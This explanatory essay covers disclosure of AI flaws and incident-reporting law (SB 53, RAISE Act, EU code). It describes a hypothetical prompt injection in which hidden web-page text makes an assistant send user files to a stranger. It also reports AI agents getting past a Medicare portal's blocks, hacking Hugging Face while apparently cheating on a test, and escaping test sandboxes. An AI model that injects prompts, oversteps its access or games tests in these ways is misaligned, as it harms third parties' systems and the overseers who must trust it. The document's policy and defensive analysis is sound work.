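A single flaw may affect many developers. CERT/CC distinguishes supply chains in which one developer writes the fix and others install it from those in which each developer has to write its own. When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company has to write its own fix. The companies share no code, so nobody can say in advance which models the jailbreak will defeat, and the finder has to test them one by one. Each additional company that learns of the flaw makes a leak more likely, which is why CERT/CC recommends shorter embargoes for large groups.

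A flaw in an AI model may have no patch. A programmer can often correct the line of code that causes an ordinary software flaw and test that the attack no longer works. A developer can train a model to refuse a jailbreak, or put a filter in front of the model, but a reworded version may still succeed. If the developer has released the model's weights, it cannot repair the copies that other people run. A deadline still puts pressure on the developer, but a realistic demand would be to measurably reduce how often the attack works and to warn deployers about the remaining risk.

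A flaw may cause harm without a security breach, as in the sociologist's test of job applications. The employers who use the model should hear of such a result at once, because 45 days of silence would only lead to more unfair rejections.

Companies handle security vulnerabilities and other safety problems separately, in ways that make it hard to know where to report. A December 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of its models and directs jailbreaks to a different address. OpenAI runs a separate bounty for safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities, and its staff may move a report from one programme to the other. OpenAI also generally does not reserve entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for problems on its own servers, which leaves other companies without a common reference for tracking them.

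The outbound policies leave a similar gap. They cover flaws in other people's software, but neither clearly covers a jailbreak that a laboratory finds in its own model and suspects would also work on a competitor's.

### One report for many recipients

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a central body to coordinate the affected developers' response. The group built part of this in 2026. For *FLARE-AI*, published that year, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC.

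They found that even experienced AI researchers often did not know where to report. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Eight had some arrangement for sharing reports with other organisations, but there was little sign that developers told their competitors about flaws that might affect them too. Only two forms asked whether the finder had already gone public or was about to, which is one of the main things a recipient needs to know to decide how fast to act.

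FLARE-AI is a single form that accepts any conduct of an AI system that violates a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, a definition that draws on the 2025 paper. It works like this:

1. The finder answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. If it does involve such material, the form stops the submission and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.
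3. Otherwise, the form asks only the questions that fit the case. Six are compulsory.
4. It produces a report that software can read and suggests who should receive it.
5. The finder downloads the report, or has the system send it to chosen developers, coordinators and databases.

FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report by default, so it does not create a central store of unfixed flaws that someone could steal. It handles the finder's paperwork well, but after the same report goes to four companies, someone still has to chase any company that does not reply, persuade all four to accept one publication date and decide what to leave out. FLARE-AI leaves that work to the recipients. Longpre and colleagues have no results yet on whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and they do not offer it as a way to meet legal reporting duties.

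No single organisation had taken on the whole job of coordinating reports of AI flaws by late 2026. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the American government, had begun to handle AI vulnerabilities alongside ordinary software vulnerabilities, as had CERT/CC and CISA. Databases such as the AI Incident Database collect reports but do not negotiate repairs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lets its member companies share information about weaknesses, but a flaw may also affect developers that are not members. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute mainly run their own tests on models.

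### A flaw in four models

Suppose a university group finds that text hidden in a web page can make an AI assistant send its user's files to a stranger. The group finds the flaw in model A, then reproduces it in models B, C and D. D's developer has released the model's weights. The table follows the case through early 2027, using CERT/CC's default deadline and the European reporting duty.

| Date | What happens | Who learns of the flaw | What stays secret |
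|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The group tests model A with its own accounts and a dummy file | Only the group | Everything |
| 12 January | The group sends the attack to A's developer and says that it plans to publish | A's developer | Everything, from everyone else |
| 18 January | The attack works on B, C and D, so the group reports to their developers and asks CERT/CC for help | The other three developers and CERT/CC | The flaw, from deployers and the public |
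| 19 January | CERT/CC accepts the case, contacts all four developers and sets publication for 5 March | Nobody new | The same |
| 3 February | D's developer has not replied, so CERT/CC tells cloud companies that it trusts and that host D | The hosts of D | The flaw, from the public and other deployers |
| 10 February | B's developer sees attackers using the flaw against European customers of its desktop assistant, and tells CERT/CC | Nobody new, apart from the attackers | The same |
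| By 11 February | B's developer sends the early warning | ENISA and the national response team | The same |
| 12 February | B's developer installs a filter, and CERT/CC publishes early, naming the four models and advising users to disconnect assistants from their files | The public | The exact hidden text |
| By 13 February | B's developer sends the full notification | The authorities learn more | The exact hidden text |
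| By 26 February | B's developer sends the final report | The authorities learn how it dealt with the flaw | The exact hidden text |
| 5 March | The group publishes its paper | The public learns how the attack works | Examples that still defeat D |

The group was right to write to A's developer before testing the other models, since waiting would have delayed a fix for A's users by six days. It could also have published a hash of its report on 11 January to prove later that it had found the flaw by then.

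Once all four developers know, they may disagree about whether A's developer should install a filter before the others are ready. With ordinary software, an early fix can reveal the flaw, because attackers compare the old code with the new. A's developer has little reason to wait, because a filter on its servers reveals much less.

Model D is the hard case because its developer cannot disable, from its own servers, the copies that other people run, and CERT/CC can reach only the larger hosts. A small company that runs D on its own machines first hears of the flaw on 12 February, after attackers have begun to use it. Warning every such company earlier would have amounted to publishing the flaw. CERT/CC can at best give advice that helps people who have no patch, and for this flaw disconnecting the assistant from private files is an effective remedy.

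If the group had instead found a jailbreak that makes all four models explain how to modify a virus, much of this timetable would not apply. CERT/CC might decline the case because the flaw doesn't put anyone's computer at risk. The European reporting deadline would probably not apply either, since asking a model a forbidden question is not a break-in. The group could send one FLARE-AI report to all four developers, but it would have to follow up with D's developer and negotiate a common disclosure date itself. It should also never publish the working prompt, because the prompt would still work on copies of D that nobody can withdraw.

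## When authorities and affected parties must be told of an incident

When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, that organisation needs to know so that it can fix the vulnerability and check what the agent took. The laboratory that ran the agent may be the only one that knows. A law that requires the laboratory to report has to specify which events must be reported, when the reporting period begins, who must be told and what information they must receive. Most AI laws name a public authority as the recipient, and few mention the victim.

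### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The dates below are in Australian time.

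| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
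| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability, inform the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the breach |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), he did not believe at that stage that the agent had reached any personal information. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, he dated the break-in to 18 June, which would put OpenAI's email 84 days later, or 83 days when both events are dated in the same time zone.

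For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done, but its security team had the breach on record for at least the other 29. A reporting deadline can shorten only the delay after a breach is recorded, because the time taken to detect it depends on how closely the company monitors its agents.

Albanese told Sam Altman that OpenAI had taken "way too long". Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, said companies should report incidents promptly, completely and to the right place, and that OpenAI's report had fallen short, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. But government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law.

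The government was also slow. Its staff took the portal offline five days after OpenAI's email and told the Prime Minister's office four days after that. Part of the delay came from OpenAI's choice of inbox, and a call to the agency's security chief would probably have saved the first day and a half.

### Events that trigger a report

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines that term narrowly. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only above the high threshold described earlier.

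The Medicare breach fell far below both thresholds. It could also have been reportable if the agent had deceived OpenAI, but the published accounts don't suggest that it did. They describe it getting around the portal's blocks. The July hack of Hugging Face apparently also fell outside the law. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 53, considers this a mistake.

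New York's RAISE Act will not fill the gap when it takes effect in January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, brought key definitions into line with California's. The New York text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not include loss of property as a trigger, which would matter a great deal for hacking. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, lists it as a further trigger in California but also calls the two states' definitions identical.

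In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That description would fit both intrusions. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the statement, and Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) dates it to 22 August. The quoted request does not mention telling the third party. When it made the request, OpenAI had had the Medicare breach on record for at least ten days.

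The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would cover incidents that have not yet caused any harm. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, these include models that try to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, thefts of model weights, and capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. This would give officials much earlier warning. But a laboratory that runs billions of tests may see many feeble attempts to evade oversight, so the thresholds for reporting would matter a great deal. The Department of Commerce would develop them in consultation with developers, researchers and security experts.

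### When the clock starts

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. The reporting section in Counsel Stack's copy does not define the word. If the Medicare breach had been reportable, OpenAI's deadline could have fallen on any of several dates:

1. 4 July, if a company discovers an incident as soon as its systems log it.
2. 27 August at the latest, if discovery means that a member of staff has recognised what happened.
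3. Some later date, if the company must first verify every important fact.

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes California as requiring a report only once an incident has definitely taken place, which favours later reporting. New York gives a developer 72 hours after it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company there cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

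If the reporting period starts when a laboratory discovers an incident, the laboratory can gain time by not looking for one. American health-privacy rules address this by treating a data breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Nobody has settled what reasonable diligence means for a laboratory with billions of agent runs to check. The monitoring rule that OpenAI wants could provide a standard. For example, if the law required a laboratory to check certain runs within a week, the reporting period could start no later than the end of that week.

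### The deadlines compared

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies how many days they have, depending on the harm. The table compares these deadlines with American ones and with those in two older fields.

| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Authority | Does it reach those affected? |
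|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for the same urgent cases | New York's Department of Financial Services; for urgent cases, a suitable authority | No |
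| EU code of practice | Serious incident involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed | Dangerous capability, security breach or safety incident | 7 days from discovery | Department of Commerce | No such duty announced |
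| S.5601, proposed | Acute national security risk | 72 hours | Department of Defense | Only if the department is itself affected |
| EU data protection law | Breach of personal data | 72 hours to the authority; "without undue delay" to the people concerned | National data protection authority | Yes, if the risk to them is high |
| American drug trials | Serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused | 15 days; 7 days if fatal or life-threatening | Food and Drug Administration | Doctors running the trials, within 15 days |

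S.5601, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September 2026, would treat the government mainly as a customer. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it would cover suppliers with at least $100 million in defence contracts for AI if they or the developer of the model they use had spent $1 billion on AI research over three years. The Secretary of Defense would have seven days to pass an urgent notice on to the armed services committees in Congress. An intrusion into a foreign statistics portal would probably not qualify as an acute risk to American national security.

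Other federal proposals could change the state deadlines. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require developers to report major incidents to the Department of Commerce and outside evaluators to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would override some state laws on incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on catastrophic risk, would also require developers to report safety incidents. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan's reworked version would expand this duty. Even without a new statute, California and New York can let developers follow a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as their own.

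### Why the victim may hear nothing

The longest-standing rules on warning affected people are in data-breach law. Since January 2026, for example, California has given businesses 30 days to tell residents that their personal data has been stolen from the business. But such laws put the duty on the organisation that held the data, which made sense when the intruder was a criminal who would never report the theft.

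When a laboratory's agent breaks into a system, the laboratory may know before the victim does, but breach law generally imposes no duty on it. Services Australia could not have warned anyone in July because it did not know about the break-in. The agent had also apparently taken no personal data, so breach law would not have applied even to the agency. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not help either, because it covers attacks on a manufacturer's products rather than attacks by them.

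A victim may not learn of the incident from the authority that received the report. In California, officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the statute does not provide for telling a private company such as Hugging Face. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign government. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028, but these will come too late to help a victim secure its servers.

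There are decent reasons for this secrecy. A report may describe a weakness that others could exploit, and a developer who expects its report to be published will write as little as possible. But neither reason applies to the owner of the system that the agent entered. The owner already bears the risk and is usually the only one who can remove it.

### What the notice must contain

California and New York both ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. This is enough for an official to count incidents or decide which to investigate, but it would not answer most of the victim's questions.

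The EU code requires more, including the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, and the company's response. A signatory sends what it knows by the first deadline, updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

OpenAI's email to Services Australia was late and badly addressed, but it contained enough useful information for the agency to begin work. OpenAI outlined how the model had got in and what kinds of files it had read. It also disclosed that the model had created a small test file on the server, and that it had found no sign of access to patient records or of continuing access. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

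The owner also needs the exact times, in a stated time zone, so that its staff can find the intrusion in their own logs. It needs to know what the laboratory has not yet checked, because "no evidence" of access means little if nobody has looked. And it needs the name of someone who can answer questions that day. When the Australian Signals Directorate began arranging a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, it had to schedule the call for five days later.

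### The rule for drug trials

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A drug under test may injure a patient in one hospital while doctors in twenty others continue to prescribe it. In the United States, the warning travels like this:

1. A doctor running the trial sees a serious event, such as liver failure, and immediately tells the sponsor, usually the drug's manufacturer.
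2. The sponsor judges whether the reaction was unexpected and whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it.
3. If so, the sponsor has 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and all participating investigators, including those running other trials of the drug.
4. If the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the FDA must hear within 7 days of the sponsor first receiving the information.

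Doctors at the other hospitals can then test their own patients' livers without waiting for the sponsor to prove that the drug was the cause.

A laboratory is in a similar position to the sponsor. Several of its teams may run the same model at once, along with outside evaluators and companies that have early access. If the model gets out of one test environment, the others need to know quickly so that they can check their own barriers and logs. The Medicare breach happened about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed the breach in June and warned every team that gave agents internet access or tested their hacking skills, one of those teams might have found the weakness involved in the July attack. This is only a possibility, since the two incidents may have had little in common technically, but the warning would have taken almost no effort.

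The drug rule is a good template for telling other test sites, but it has to be combined with a separate duty to tell the owner of any system the model has entered. The drug rule does not require the sponsor to call the patient with liver failure, because a doctor is already treating the patient, who also agreed to take part. Services Australia had not agreed to anything and had nobody already helping it, so it needed a direct warning.

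The sponsor's duty to warn also covers only its own drug. A manufacturer does not have to warn a rival that is testing a similar compound, although the FDA sees both companies' reports and can act on a pattern across them. An AI authority could similarly warn every laboratory about a type of failure without naming the company that reported it.

### Hugging Face and the Anthropic incidents

Hugging Face learned of the July attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and disclosed this the next day.

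On those dates, OpenAI would have met a 72-hour deadline that started when it reasonably believed an incident had occurred. But Hugging Face had to investigate for a week after the attack without knowing who the intruder was. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive calling the attack "unlike anything we've seen before". He might have been less baffled if he had known that the attackers were AI agents trying to cheat in a test. OpenAI could also have supplied its record of the agents' actions, which a victim can otherwise reconstruct only from the traces the agents left.

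Victims can help close this gap. Both state laws give members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents, so a company that suspects an AI agent caused an incident can tell the state before any laboratory comes forward. The state may then ask the few developers whose models could have done it. But neither law requires officials to review such a report, and the victim may be unable to tell an AI agent from a skilled human.

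Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken out of test environments and into the systems of three outside organisations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the misconfigured evaluations dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest ones three to four months later. The affected organisations may have heard well before then. To judge how promptly Anthropic told them, readers would need the date it noticed each intrusion and the date it contacted each organisation. A law requiring companies to record both dates would make that delay measurable.

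In September, when OpenAI disclosed six further incidents overseas, news reports said it had promised to publish cases that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those that needed a minor investigation within twelve. An Australian minister's employee, trying to work out from these reports what OpenAI would do next, emailed Services Australia to ask whether the Medicare breach fell into either category.

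### False alarms, lawsuits and attackers

Early warnings will sometimes be wrong. If one agent run in ten million looked like a break-in, a review of a billion runs would produce a hundred warnings, and each recipient would have to spend days checking its systems. Services Australia's specialists took until the fifth day to confirm OpenAI's warning.

Companies can report too many incidents, as drug regulators have found. Sponsors sent the FDA so many reports of events with no clear link to the drug that it tightened the criteria in 2010, but the problem persisted. FDA staff later examined a sample of 160 urgent reports from cancer trials and judged only about one in seven informative. Doctors who receive many uninformative reports may stop reading them.

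This is a good argument against reporting every oddity, but a weak one when an intrusion is probable. The reasonable-belief standard already excludes runs that merely look strange. The company can also send a brief first notice that states how sure it is, then correct it later. SB 53 lets developers amend their reports, and Moran's bill would provide for an initial report followed by supplements. The recipient can match its response to the stakes. Taking a statistics portal offline for a day because of a mistaken warning does little harm, but a hospital would want better evidence before disconnecting its patient records.

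Companies also worry that a notice will be used against them in court. A lawyer may reasonably advise waiting until the facts are clear, since an early admission can prove both damaging and untrue. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity sensibly provides that notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability, though the victim can still sue over the intrusion. Waiting also carries legal risk, because a jury that hears of a month's silence may conclude that the company was hiding something.

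The fear of helping attackers applies mostly to publication. Criminals won't learn where to look from a private message to the owner, provided it goes to a secure address that few people read. Services Australia took the portal offline eight days before Albanese spoke about it publicly, which seems the right order.

Victims may also want silence for a worse reason, such as avoiding embarrassment. While the Australian investigation continued, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent. That was reasonable while the vulnerability might still be open, but a veto with no time limit would let a laboratory and an embarrassed agency keep the incident quiet together. If the agent had read patients' records, those patients would have had their own claim to know, and neither OpenAI nor the agency should have been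 able to waive it for them.

### Missed deadlines and staff reports

A deadline also gives employees something definite to report. Suppose an agent disrupts a hospital's computers, injuring a patient, and the laboratory establishes this on 1 March 2027. The laboratory must report the incident to California by 16 March and, if the RAISE Act covers the model, to New York by 4 March. An engineer who learns on 20 March that the laboratory has filed nothing can report a breach of law by giving the date it established what happened and the deadline it missed.

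In California, the state's general whistleblower statute protects that report whatever the engineer's job. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, as Gluck points out, but New York's general whistleblower law also covers reports that an employer has broken the law. The company has reason to take such a report seriously, because a first violation of the RAISE Act can cost it up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million.

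Companies report incidents in confidence, so the engineer may not be sure that nobody has filed a report, but a reasonable belief is enough. An empty field in the incident log would support that belief, and a manager's message asking everyone to wait until after a launch would support it strongly.

Staff can also help establish when a company "discovered" an incident. A company that reports late will probably argue that it had not understood the incident earlier. The evidence against that is in its internal messages, and an employee who can tell an investigator which ones to request can save months of work. In the Medicare case, outsiders learned that OpenAI had the breach on record by 12 August only because an Australian senator asked for the government's papers.

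None of this would have helped an OpenAI employee who saw that record in August and thought Australia should know. No American AI law required the company to tell Services Australia, so the employee could not have reported its silence as a violation. The breach was also too small to count as a catastrophic risk. If California had set a deadline for developers to notify the owners of systems their models had breached, the employee could have reported a violation as soon as the deadline passed.
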